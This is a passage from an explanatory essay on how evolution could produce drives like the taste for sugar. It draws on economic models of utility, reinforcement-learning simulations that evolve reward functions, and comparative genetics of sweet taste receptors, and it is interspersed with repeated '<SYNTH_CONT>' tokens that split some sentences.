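where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two chances. That is about 390 lifetimes with the food and as many without it, for each food. In a band with 25 mothers in each generation, it would take some thirty generations to collect them, and somebody would have to keep the records. Nobody needs to be as careful as a scientist, of course. But someone who compared one lifetime with the food and one without would pick the better diet only about 56% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

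Selection draws on a much larger sample than one individual can, because everyone in the population adds to it in every generation. As Robson puts it, a utility function replaces one individual's experience with that of many. A 10% reproductive advantage is large in evolutionary terms, and people who had it would double in number relative to the others in about seven generations.

People can, however, learn from experience where to find food. Someone who eats twice a day for forty years eats about 29,000 meals. Suppose fruit is ripe on 60% of her visits to one grove and 40% of her visits to another. By the same scientific standard, she needs about 94 visits to each to be sure which is better. At two visits a day, that takes three months. This works only because she already likes ripe fruit. If she cared only about her children, she would learn almost nothing from each meal.

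Animals do this kind of learning well. In a 1978 experiment that Robson cites, great tits chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. They sampled both before settling on one, and came within 5% of the highest possible return.

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after slot machines. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that individuals can adapt quickly to such problems, whatever the unknown probabilities are, if their utility reflects the rate at which they can expect to have offspring. They don't need beliefs about the probabilities, only a simple rule. Vromen describes this rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* as trying the two options in turn, keeping a running total of the difference in enjoyment, and staying with the better one once the total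 is large enough. Robson also shows that any rule that works for all possible probabilities must implicitly use the same utility function.

### Which goals should become drives

These models suggest that a goal is likely to become a drive under three conditions. Its link to fitness must have stayed the same for many generations, or selection would have had nothing consistent to act on. People must often find out whether they have reached the goal, so that the reward can teach them how to reach it. They must also be bad at judging how much it matters, because otherwise they would pursue it without a special reward.

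| Goal | Stable link to fitness | Frequent feedback | Link badly judged | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-rich food | Yes | Yes, at every meal | Yes | Drive |
| Money | No, too recent | Yes | No, people know what it buys | Learned want |
| Many grandchildren | Yes | No, few and decades later | No | Weak drive or none |
| Avoiding snakes | Yes | No, a bite may be fatal | Yes | Ready-made fear |

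Samuelson and Swinkels use an example to explain why snakes are an exception to the condition about feedback. Suppose that each crossing of a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bite, that bites are always fatal, and that people otherwise notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the other 998 ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous each time, but survivors will know to avoid it. Somebody who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and if she crosses it every day, she has about a two in three chance of dying within three years. Selection should therefore produce fear of dangers that people might underestimate until it is too late. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why many people stay afraid of a snake even when they hear that it is harmless, while few are afraid of mushrooms.

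The conditions seem to work well for this short list, but partly because of hindsight. Once we know that people enjoy eating, it is easy to say that they judge the value of food badly. An observer who had never met a human would have to find out what ancestral people could and couldn't judge, which is harder than finding out what they ate. The stability condition is the easiest to apply, because she could learn much of what she needed from the environment alone.

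### What the theory leaves open

As with the avoidance of incest, this doesn't determine which sensory cue will stand for the goal. Taste, smell, texture or the feeling of a full stomach could each signal energy. Rayo and Robson mention research suggesting that people with compatible immune systems smell good to each other. Their theory can explain why such an attraction would help, but not why it works by smell.

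The number of drives is also uncertain. Rayo and Robson cite a recent list of basic pleasures that includes food, prestige, warmth, sex and a good view, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 26 categories of simple pleasures and pains. Five broad rewards and 26 narrow ones could produce much the same behaviour in the ancestral environment, so an observer who predicted the behaviour could still be wrong about what people would enjoy.

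Even someone who knew that fear of snakes would be useful couldn't have said how complete it would be at birth. Rhesus monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to be after seeing another monkey react with fear. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. Rayo and Robson think this fits their model, in which an individual should pay more attention to the choices of others where selection's information is more precise. But the experiments were published in 1989, long before the model, so the model can't be said to have predicted their results.

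### Could anyone have wanted fitness?

Another explanation for why humans don't want fitness is that the concept is too recent. Selection can strengthen a motive only if some people already have it and act on it, and nobody could want to spread their genes before people knew about genes.

But ancestral people could understand the idea of having many surviving grandchildren, which matches fitness much more closely than sweetness or sexual pleasure does. If a missing concept were the only obstacle, humans should want grandchildren more than anything else. Many people like the idea of having two or three, but few would be happier at the thought of a hundred, and most spend their days on other things. The missing concept is therefore at most a small part of the explanation.

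The economists' argument about information is better. Someone who wanted only grandchildren would have to estimate how each meal, quarrel and friendship would affect how many she had decades later, and the calculation about diets shows how little she could learn about this from her own life. Having the concept would give her few of the beliefs she needed to reach that goal.

This still doesn't explain why the wish for descendants is so weak. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, successful reproduction keeps its value of 1 when selection adds a pleasure in food, and a value of zero or less would be harmful. In Rayo and Robson's model, the extra feelings are also added to a concern for offspring. Taken literally, the models predict that people will want both food and descendants and will give up some of one for the other. An observer who relied on them would probably have predicted a strong wish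 for descendants.

The point about close decisions suggests one explanation. If people already wanted sex and loved the children they had, a separate wish for descendants would have changed few of their decisions, at least while they had no reliable contraception and conception gave no visible sign. Another possibility is that ancestral minds were not good enough at planning forty years ahead, which takes time and effort. Selection also works by modifying existing brains, and there may have been no gene variants that strengthened this wish without causing harm elsewhere. The models don't show which explanation is right.

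### Criticisms of the economists

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object that the economists count an individual's own offspring and ignore inclusive fitness, so they can't explain altruism. In a model that rewards only a woman's own reproduction, she has no reason to help her sister's children, and an observer who used it to predict human drives would miss much of what people feel for their families. But the fault is easy to correct, because "success" in Samuelson and Swinkels's model can be anything that selection favours, including the survival of a niece. The argument about who knows what stays the same. It may even be stronger, because people would find it harder to judge how much a niece's survival counts than how much their own child's does.

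Korb and Brumley accept the central idea that rewards fill the gaps in people's predictions. They accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of wrongly inferring from it that rewards are unrelated to fitness. They are right that this doesn't follow, but Samuelson and Swinkels themselves say that a choice with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility.

Vromen's criticism is more damaging. He argues that Robson gives no evidence that ancestral people ever faced the kind of problem he describes, and assumes the utility function when he should be explaining it. The simple rule for bandit problems also requires a good memory. Vromen proposes a rule that needs no memory, where people stay with an option if their latest experience was satisfying enough and otherwise switch. People who followed this rule might keep switching forever, so the same utility function would no longer guarantee success.

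Vromen also thinks Robson leaves out an alternative. Robson compares people who have fixed desires and reason freely about them with automata whose every choice is inborn. Evolutionary psychologists describe a mind made of many specialized mechanisms, each of which responds to its own kind of situation and mixes beliefs with desires. If they are right, a list of rewards would leave out part of what selection built, such as a readiness to notice cheats, a proposed mechanism that Vromen mentions. The three conditions could still help predict what people would want, but would be less useful for predicting how they would behave.

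Researchers can avoid some of the hindsight in such models by evolving reward functions in software, where they don't know the result in advance.

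## Simulations that evolve reward functions

An experimenter who simulates a small world knows the rules for where food appears, what does harm and how the creatures learn, because she wrote them. She can predict which rewards will evolve and then run the program to check, which nobody can do for humans.

### How the experiments work

Most of these programs use *reinforcement learning*. An agent, here a simple program that moves and acts, receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The *reward function* is the rule that decides how much reward each situation brings. Engineers usually write it by hand, but in these experiments it evolves, or a computer searches for it, and it plays the part of inherited drives. The agent also learns to value places and events that lead to reward, much as people learn new wants.

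Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a general way to ask which reward function is best, now called the optimal-reward framework. It starts with an agent that learns in a fixed way, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments into which the agent might be born, and a measure of fitness that scores a whole lifetime. To test a candidate, a computer picks an environment at random, lets an agent with that reward function live there and records its fitness. It does this many times and takes the average. The optimal reward function, *r*\*, is the candidate with the highest average:

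*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent that learns from *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over environments and luck.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave a longer account in 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which they require the candidate reward functions to include one that follows fitness directly. If fitness were the number of children, this candidate would give a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time. The winner can never do worse than this candidate, so the question is whether any other reward function does better.

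### Hunger and thirst

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water, in positions that change between lifetimes but not within one. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

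Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost 0.04 more reward at each step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-following one had some penalty of this kind, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

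An observer who read the rules could easily have predicted that thirst would be unpleasant, but she would have needed the search, or something like it, to predict the 0.04. She would probably have been wrong about the bottom row, where a fed agent gets twice as much reward if it is thirsty. An agent is both fed and thirsty only if thirst returns just as it eats, which happens at about one meal in ten, so the exact value may not have mattered much.

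The observer would have found it harder still to see why ordinary hunger should carry a small penalty. The agent starts with value estimates close to zero for every action. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried begin to look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. Singh and colleagues think this is why a reward function that rewarded eating and gave zero otherwise did very badly. To predict this, the observer would have to know how the agent learns as well as where the food and water are.

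### Boxes and worms

In another experiment, the grid held two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the single step when the box was half open. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent spent its early life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. An agent with the best fitness-following reward had to learn this from scratch.

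In a version where the boxes always held food, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open. Opening a box was pleasant in this version and only less unpleasant in the other. A prediction that opening boxes would be more rewarding than leaving them alone would have been right in both versions, but a prediction that opening them would be pleasant would have been right only in this one.

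The largest gain came in an experiment where the agent, drawn as a bird, looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and after it eats, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead, but it wrongly assumes that what it senses at each moment is all there is to know. Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions of the form

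reward = *a* × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards it for doing things it hasn't done lately. Birds lived for 10,000 steps, in 200 randomly chosen environments.

| Reward | *a* | *b* | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
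| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms usually got stuck after eating one, because it expected to find food where it had found it before. The best reward function gives 0.147 for eating and about 0.49 for repeating an action the bird took two steps earlier, so it weights novelty much more heavily than food. The food term is still necessary, because without it the bird would eat only by accident.

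The environment alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the reward for novelty, because a bird that remembered which corridors it had searched could have managed without one. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, which agrees with the economists' argument that drives correct for what individuals don't know. But they put novelty into the formula because they expected exploration to help, so they had already predicted what kind of reward would win, and the search found only the proportions.

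### Reward functions as programs

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved reward functions as small computer programs in the hungry-thirsty world. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the best reward function from the earlier search, because its values didn't have to come from a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input gave a slightly better result. Niekum then added two or four inputs of random numbers, which slowed evolution only a little. These were early results from a single small world. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that the method should help most when environments vary, when they change over time or when agents have short lives.

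Simulations that evolve reward functions as programs could in principle find a reward that nobody had thought of, since the programs can combine their inputs in any way. *Habitats* (2026) describes a recent system of this type, in which each reward function is a Python program paired with an agent that has learned from it. Surviving pairs keep what the agent has learned, whereas a human child has to learn from scratch.

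### Populations without a score

In all these experiments a computer calculates a fitness score and uses it to pick the winners. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) removed the score. Its agents move around a flat world, gaining energy by eating and losing it by moving or staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child, and one that is old or short of energy is more likely to die. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, and must learn everything else for itself. The reward function has two weights, one for food and one for movement, which Kanagawa and Doya compare to the pleasure of eating and to fatigue. They expected the food weight to become positive and the movement weight negative, since movement uses energy.

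They ran each world five times, for 300 to 400 generations in the baseline world. The food weight became positive in all five baseline runs. The movement weight became slightly negative in three and strongly positive in two, which surprised them. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which haven't yet learned where to find food, though it may later make adults waste energy.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
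|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | Positive, mostly large | Slightly negative or strongly positive |
| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | Positive | Either, but slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear tendency |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | Little change | Little change |
| Food cluster that moves between corners | 6,794 | Like baseline | Mostly negative in all runs |

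An observer could therefore have safely predicted that food would become rewarding, but only in worlds where food was hard enough to find. In the easy worlds, an agent could survive with almost any reward function, so selection on it was weak. The movement weight was harder to predict. An observer might have seen why saving energy mattered more when food kept moving, but could hardly have predicted which way the weight would evolve in each baseline run, because the runs had identical rules.

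Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. When it gave only a fifth of the normal energy, its weight ranged from clearly negative to positive across runs. When it was poisonous and reduced the agent's energy, its weight became positive in most runs. Hardly any observer would have predicted this liking for poison. It did little harm because the world could hold 120 normal items and only 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate both in that proportion would still gain about 0.6 units of energy per item. Some mutations were also large, so a weight that selection barely affected could drift far from zero by chance. The result shows that a harmful taste can persist when it does little damage, and it gives some reason to expect weak drives to be less predictable than strong ones.

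### Predators and pits

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) later added predators with their own reward functions. Prey and predators could evolve a positive or negative reward for seeing members of either group. An observer who reasoned from the economists' example of the swamp full of snakes would expect the prey to be born afraid of predators.

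Fear of predators prevailed in three of the five runs under the standard settings. In the other two, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya think that living in groups partly replaced individual escape. Both strategies appeared together in one run, where the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. The first mostly lacked fear and formed larger groups, while the second turned away from predators and spent more time alone. The fearful lineage became the more numerous only between 8 and 9 million steps, so whether fear prevailed depended on the point in the run.

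Stronger predators, with wider mouths, produced both more fear and more attraction to other prey, while scarcer food made more of the prey solitary. Knowing only that life was hard would therefore not have been enough to predict whether the animals would be sociable.

When predators had the widest mouths, their reward for eating even became negative. Predators that found eating very rewarding could wipe out their own food supply, and in one run they died out soon after the number of prey fell sharply. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may have kept predators from overhunting. This explanation is tentative because the comparison rests on five runs and leaves out the one that ended in extinction. Extinctions were a bigger problem in the world with the most food, where Kanagawa and Doya report only 5 of 13 runs.

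The obvious prediction failed most clearly when fixed pits replaced the predators. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, which was serious because it needed between 20 and 30 to reproduce. Yet in all five reported runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. Food tended to collect around the pits, and agents that went there could eat well, though many died nearby. Some survived three or four falls. An observer who knew that pits were harmful would have predicted fear. To predict the positive reward, she would have had to foresee that the agents' own feeding would leave most of the remaining food in dangerous places.

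Even perfect knowledge of the starting conditions may therefore not be enough to predict creatures' drives when they change the world they live in. A related reason, given in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that when every agent is learning, the reward function that best matches fitness keeps changing, so evolution has no fixed point to settle at. An observer trying to predict a prey animal's rewards would have to predict its predators' rewards at the same time.

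### Parents that feed their young

Some simulations have no reward function. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a small neural network chose each agent's actions and did not change during the agent's life. Offspring received a copy of the parent's network with small random changes. An agent could eat a plant or give a neighbour the same amount of energy, but giving did not help the agent itself survive. The agents could tell adults from infants and recognize their own offspring.

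Taylor-Davies and colleagues started from Hamilton's rule. In their simulations, a child is almost a copy of its parent, so relatedness is close to 1 and feeding should spread when the child gains more than the parent loses. They made life harder for infants by reducing the energy infants got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or slowing them down. As predicted, there was more feeding in worlds where fed infants gained more, and parents directed more of it to their own offspring. The benefit to infants explained only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, so the rule predicted the overall trend much better than the amount of feeding in any one world.

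Taylor-Davies and colleagues also tested how the agents directed food to their offspring. When they removed the agents' ability to recognize their young, the link between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they made newborns appear at random places instead of next to their parents, so proximity guided feeding more than the signal that identified offspring did. Someone who predicted parental care from the rules would have been right but might well have guessed the wrong cue, as she might have with the Westermarck mechanism.

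The agents had no inner reward, so the result shows that selection can produce the behaviour, but not that it would produce anything like love of one's children. Taylor-Davies and colleagues list as limitations that the agents had no learning or memory and could recognize no relatives except their direct offspring.

### What the small worlds leave out

The experimenters nearly always chose what the reward function could respond to. Kanagawa and Doya's prey had four weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Evolution could make each of these rewarding or punishing and change how strongly, but it could not have produced a pleasure in music or a dislike of one particular smell. Anyone who tried to list human drives this way would have had to think of the candidates first. Niekum's programs were less restricted, but they too could use only the inputs he supplied.

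Kanagawa and Doya also adjusted how much energy their agents needed to stay alive so that the populations would last. In the 2024 study, doubling this amount led to extinction in nine of ten test runs. Their agents reproduce without mates, and none of these simulated worlds has anything like language, tools or trade. We can therefore learn something from the simulations about food and danger, but nothing about how a drive leads to a desire for ice cream once freezers exist.

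Researchers' surprise at a result may only mean that they hadn't thought about it for long. They also came up with their explanations afterwards, so Gould and Lewontin's complaint about stories that always fit applies here too. But these explanations are easy to test in a simulation. For example, someone could spread the food evenly around the pits and see whether the agents came to fear them.

### Simulating the selection of human minds

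In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer proposes a more ambitious version, using neural networks to simulate the selection that shaped human minds. He compares studying the mind through ordinary AI systems to studying fish by looking at submarines, and he wants scientists to build the equivalent of a robot fish. In the method's inner loop, a network learns during one "lifetime". The outer loop represents evolution and adjusts the network's starting state and way of learning before the next lifetime.

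Grimmer's central example assumes that a child faces a series of tasks and that each failure brings some risk of death. Its evolutionary success is then

log *F* = Σ *L*(θₙ),

where θₙ is the state of the network after *n* steps of learning, *L* is the logarithm of its chance of surviving at that stage, and the sum runs over childhood. This rewards fast learning. Suppose one child has a 90% chance of surviving each of its first ten tasks and never fails again, while another has a 98% chance at each of twenty tasks. The first becomes more skilled, but only 35% of such children would survive, compared with 67% of the second kind. Grimmer also shows that a lineage under mutation and selection behaves like a noisy version of the step-by-step improvement that engineers already use to train networks, which would make large simulations practical.

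The aim is for evolution, rather than the engineer, to determine how much a mind knows at birth and how much it learns. For language, Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of parents and children over 100,000 years would have taken in about 730 billion words, an amount that AI developers already handle. To evolve drives, a simulation would also have to include food, illness, rivals and relatives in realistic proportions, and its builders would have to find out those proportions without inferring them from what people want today.

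## Sweet preference: from ripe fruit to sucralose and ice cream

If ancestral diet explains why humans like sugar, it should also explain which other species like it. Researchers can test this without relying on simulations by examining the genes of animals with different diets and offering the animals sugar water.

### Tasting sugar

Humans and most other mammals detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, on the surface of some taste bud cells. When a sugar molecule fits into the receptor, the cell sends a signal towards the brain. T1R3 can also join with a third protein, T1R1, to form a receptor that responds to amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and gives broth its savoury taste.

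An animal could detect sugar without liking it, but human babies like it from birth, so the taste for sweetness is a good example of a drive. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet, sour and bitter liquid on the tongues of newborns who had not yet been fed. The sweet drops made them relax their faces and suck, and the bitter ones made them gape. Other experimenters found that babies one to three days old drink more sugar solution than water, and drink more the sweeter the solution is.

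Sweetness was also a reliable sign of energy. Starch turns into sugar as many fruits ripen, honey is about 80% sugar, and breast milk contains lactose, a mildly sweet sugar. Until people learned to make sweeteners, almost anything that tasted sweet was worth eating. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* gives the traditional view that the basic tastes evolved to steer animals towards calories and away from poisons. Sweetness also meets the economists' three conditions for a drive.

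### Animals that lost the taste

Cats live on meat and are indifferent to sugar. In tests reported in *Cats and Carbohydrates*, they could not tell sugar water from plain water, although they respond to salty, bitter and sour tastes and to amino acids.

Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to the gene for T1R2. The cat's version lacks 247 of the gene's chemical letters. Cells read these letters in threes, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so everything after the gap is misread until a false stop signal ends the protein early. The team found T1R3 but no T1R2 protein in cats' taste buds. Six more unrelated cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same gap. Earlier tests had shown that tigers and cheetahs don't prefer sweetened water either.

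Li and colleagues could not tell whether the gene stopped working before or after the ancestors of cats stopped eating plants. If the gene failed first, losing the ability to taste sweetness may have helped make them strict carnivores. An observer who predicted the loss from the diet would then have been right about the loss but wrong about its cause.

*Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals* (Jiang, Josue and colleagues, 2012) examined the same gene in 12 other species from Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears, seals and hyenas. Seven had a broken copy, and all seven eat only meat or fish: the sea lion, fur seal, harbour seal, Asian small-clawed otter, spotted hyena, fossa and banded linsang. The aardwolf, Canadian otter, spectacled bear, raccoon and red wolf had a working copy (*Extensive taste loss in mammals*, 2012). The team also gave two of the species taste tests,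 in which the Asian otter was indifferent to sugar water and the spectacled bear preferred it (National Geographic, *A lack of taste*).

Scientific American's *Carnivores Have Evolved to Pick Meats over Sweets* notes that the sea lion and fur seal share many of their mutations, so they probably inherited the loss from a common ancestor. The seven broken genes therefore represent about six separate losses, or seven with the cats. *Massive Losses of Taste Receptor Genes in Toothed and Baleen Whales* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) studied 12 whale species and found that every sweet, savoury and bitter receptor gene successfully sequenced was broken. In 10 of the 13 genes, the whales shared an early stop signal. This points to losses in their common ancestor, so the 12 species are much closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

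Dolphins and sea lions have also lost their savoury taste, which detects protein, perhaps because they swallow their food whole. Someone who knew only that these animals ate fish would probably have expected them to keep it.

### Exceptions among the meat eaters

The Canadian otter lives mainly on fish and still has a working sweet receptor gene. *A Matter of Taste*, a review of lost taste genes, reports that the ferret, another strict carnivore, has one too. The aardwolf, which eats insects, also has one.

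These exceptions make sense if carnivores gain nothing by losing the taste, and Scientific American reports no evidence that they do. In an animal that eats fruit, selection removes broken copies of the gene. When its descendants stop eating fruit, selection no longer removes them, but the gene still works until a mutation that breaks it happens to arise and spread.

This can take a long time. Suppose that one copy of the gene in a million breaks in each generation, and that a broken copy does no harm. Population genetics then predicts that a species will lose the gene about once in a million generations, however large the species is. The chance that it still has a working gene after *t* generations is

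e^(−*t* / 1,000,000).

If a generation lasts five years, a species that gave up plants two million years ago has had 400,000 generations since, and the chance that it can still taste sweetness is about 67%. After ten million years the chance is about 14%. The mutation rate and generation length are only assumptions, but the calculation shows why one species may have lost the taste while another with the same diet still has it. Their diet lets both lose it without harm, but when each does so depends on luck.

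Delay may not explain every exception, because the sweet receptor also occurs in the gut and pancreas, where it might be useful to an animal that never eats sugar.

### How hummingbirds got it back

Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs and, according to *The avian taste system*, have no gene for T1R2, which forms half of the sweet receptor. Some nevertheless live on nectar. An observer who knew what hummingbirds eat would expect them to like sugar, but she might well change her mind if she also knew they lacked T1R2.

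Hummingbirds do like sugar. Maude Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds by transformation of the ancestral umami receptor*, found that the birds' savoury receptor, T1R1 with T1R3, had changed to respond to sugars. They traced much of the change to 19 amino acids. The preferences of captive and wild hummingbirds matched what the altered receptor could detect. Swifts, their closest relatives, eat insects, and their version of the receptor doesn't respond to sugars. Songbirds also regained a taste for sugar, through a separate set of changes to the same receptor.

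*Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* reports that the hummingbird's receptor still responds to amino acids as well as sugars, and that it varies considerably between hummingbird species. We don't know whether sugar tastes sweet to hummingbirds, as it does to humans.

| Animal | Main food | Prediction from diet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sea lion, spotted hyena | Meat or fish | No sweet taste | Broken T1R2 gene |
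| Vampire bats | Blood | No sweet taste | Sweet and savoury taste both lost |
| Canadian otter, ferret | Meat or fish | No sweet taste | Working T1R2 gene |
| Spectacled bear, raccoon | Plants and animals | Sweet taste | Working T1R2 gene |
| Hummingbird | Nectar | Sweet taste | Regained through the savoury receptor |

The prediction is more reliable for animals that eat sugar than for those that don't. *Expansion of sweet taste receptor genes in grass carp* reports that almost all mammals that eat plants and consume sugar have a working T1R2 gene. An observer who knew that human ancestors ate fruit could therefore have been confident that humans would taste sugar. But she would have been nearly as confident knowing only that they were primates, since most mammals inherit the receptor and keep it. Birds are a better test of how much she could predict from the environment, because they had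 to evolve the taste again, and nectar feeders did so. She could not have predicted from the flowers which receptor they would use.

### Aspartame and the shape of a receptor

The receptor responds to the shape and chemistry of a molecule, and many molecules that are not sugars fit it. Aspartame is made of two joined amino acids and is about 200 times as sweet as table sugar, so a drink needs very little of it. Humans, apes and Old World monkeys taste aspartame as sweet. New World monkeys, such as squirrel monkeys and marmosets, do not, although they eat plenty of fruit and like sugar.

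The ancestral diets of these monkeys can't explain the difference, since aspartame did not exist until 1965. Human sensitivity to it is a by-product of small differences in the receptor. Mice can't taste aspartame either, but when researchers replaced their T1R2 gene with the human one in 2003, the mice became attracted to it. The same researchers also put a receptor for a synthetic drug into the sweet-sensing cells of mice, which then eagerly drank water containing the drug. Ordinary mice ignored it. Whatever activates those cells is attractive, whether or not it provides energy.

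Taste tests on several species of Carnivora showed in 2009 that red pandas prefer aspartame to water. Researchers had thought that only Old World monkeys, apes and humans would do so. A rule based on ancestry would therefore have failed, as would one based on diet. An observer needs to know the detailed structure of an animal's receptor to predict which substances it will find sweet.

Even chemists working with the molecules did not predict which would be sweet. They discovered the sweetness of saccharin, cyclamate and aspartame when traces on their hands or cigarettes accidentally reached their mouths. Sucralose is table sugar with three of its chemical groups replaced by chlorine atoms, and it is about 600 times as sweet. According to the usual story, a researcher discovered its sweetness in 1976 because he was asked to "test" it and heard "taste".

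Sweetness was an imperfect guide to energy in the ancestral environment too. A few African plants make proteins that taste intensely sweet but contain very little energy, perhaps to get animals to spread their seeds without having to make much sugar. One of these proteins, brazzein, tastes sweet to humans, but gorillas have changes in their T1R3 gene that may prevent them from tasting it. In 2016, researchers interpreted these changes as a possible defence against being deceived by the plant. An observer who knew African plants well might have foreseen that something could taste sweet without providing much energy, but could not have foreseen sucralose.

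### A second signal from the gut

Sweetness is not the only thing that attracts mice to sugar. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, gave mice a choice between a glucose solution and one sweetened with acesulfame K, an artificial sweetener. At first the mice drank about equally from both, but after two days they drank almost entirely from the glucose solution. Mice genetically modified so that they could not taste sweetness also learned to prefer the sugar.

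The preference came from the gut. Glucose in the intestine, but not the sweetener, activated a group of neurons in the brainstem through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. When the team silenced these neurons, the mice no longer learned to prefer sugar. The team could also make mice prefer a flavour they hadn't much liked by artificially activating the neurons whenever the mice drank it.

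The gut's signal is also only a proxy for energy, because it depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose through the wall of the intestine. A substance that SGLT1 carries because it resembles glucose, but that the body cannot use as fuel, still activated the neurons and became attractive. SGLT1 doesn't carry fructose, although honey contains more fructose than glucose.

An observer listing drives would need to write more than "sweetness". At least in mice, selection produced two rewards for sugar, a taste that works within seconds and a signal from the gut that takes hours or days to change behaviour. The ancestors of mice and humans nearly always got both together, so no record of what they ate could have shown whether they were pursuing the taste, the gut signal, or both. Separating the two required a sweet substance without glucose. An observer who listed only the taste would have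 predicted that mice would like acesulfame K as much as sugar, which is true for only about a day.

Humans also have SGLT1, but the evidence that the gut affects their preferences in the same way is much less complete. People buy large amounts of sugar-free sweet drinks, often because they want the taste without the calories. An observer might have predicted in general terms that if a drive rewards taste rather than energy, people who understand the difference may try to get the taste without the energy.

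### Supernormal stimuli

Niko Tinbergen showed that an artificial object can attract an animal more than the natural one does. He called such objects *supernormal stimuli*. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. In other experiments, oystercatchers tried to sit on eggs several times the size of their own.

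Selection acted only on the chick's response to things that occurred in gulls' nests. A rule such as "peck at whatever is long, thin, red and high in contrast" picked out the parent's bill well enough, and nests contained no striped rods, so it didn't matter how chicks would respond to one. Many other rules would have worked equally well in the nest, and each would have made a different artificial object especially attractive. An observer who knew the nest could have predicted that some such objects would exist, but would have needed to know the rule to predict what they looked like.

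Writers often describe ice cream as a supernormal stimulus for humans, on the grounds that no ancestral food combined so much sugar and fat. Yudkowsky used to make this argument. A critic pointed out online that honey and animal fat were both available to ancestral people, who could simply have poured one over the other. The approximate figures support the critic:

| Food | Sugar | Fat | Energy from both, per 100 g |
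|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 12% | almost none | 50 kcal |
| Ice cream | 20% | 10% | 170 kcal |
| Honey | 82% | none | 330 kcal |
| Equal weights of honey and animal fat | 41% | 50% | 610 kcal |

Yudkowsky conceded the point, though he thought it made the example more interesting. If people simply wanted as much sugar and fat as possible, they would prefer the mixture in the last row. Instead they prefer ice cream, which has about a quarter of the energy, and it has to be cold. Cold matters partly because a protein that passes on the sweet signal inside taste cells works less well at low temperatures, so melted ice cream tastes sweeter than frozen, and often too sweet. This is another fact about the chemistry of taste cells that can't be inferred from the ancestral environment.

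### Bear fat with honey and salt

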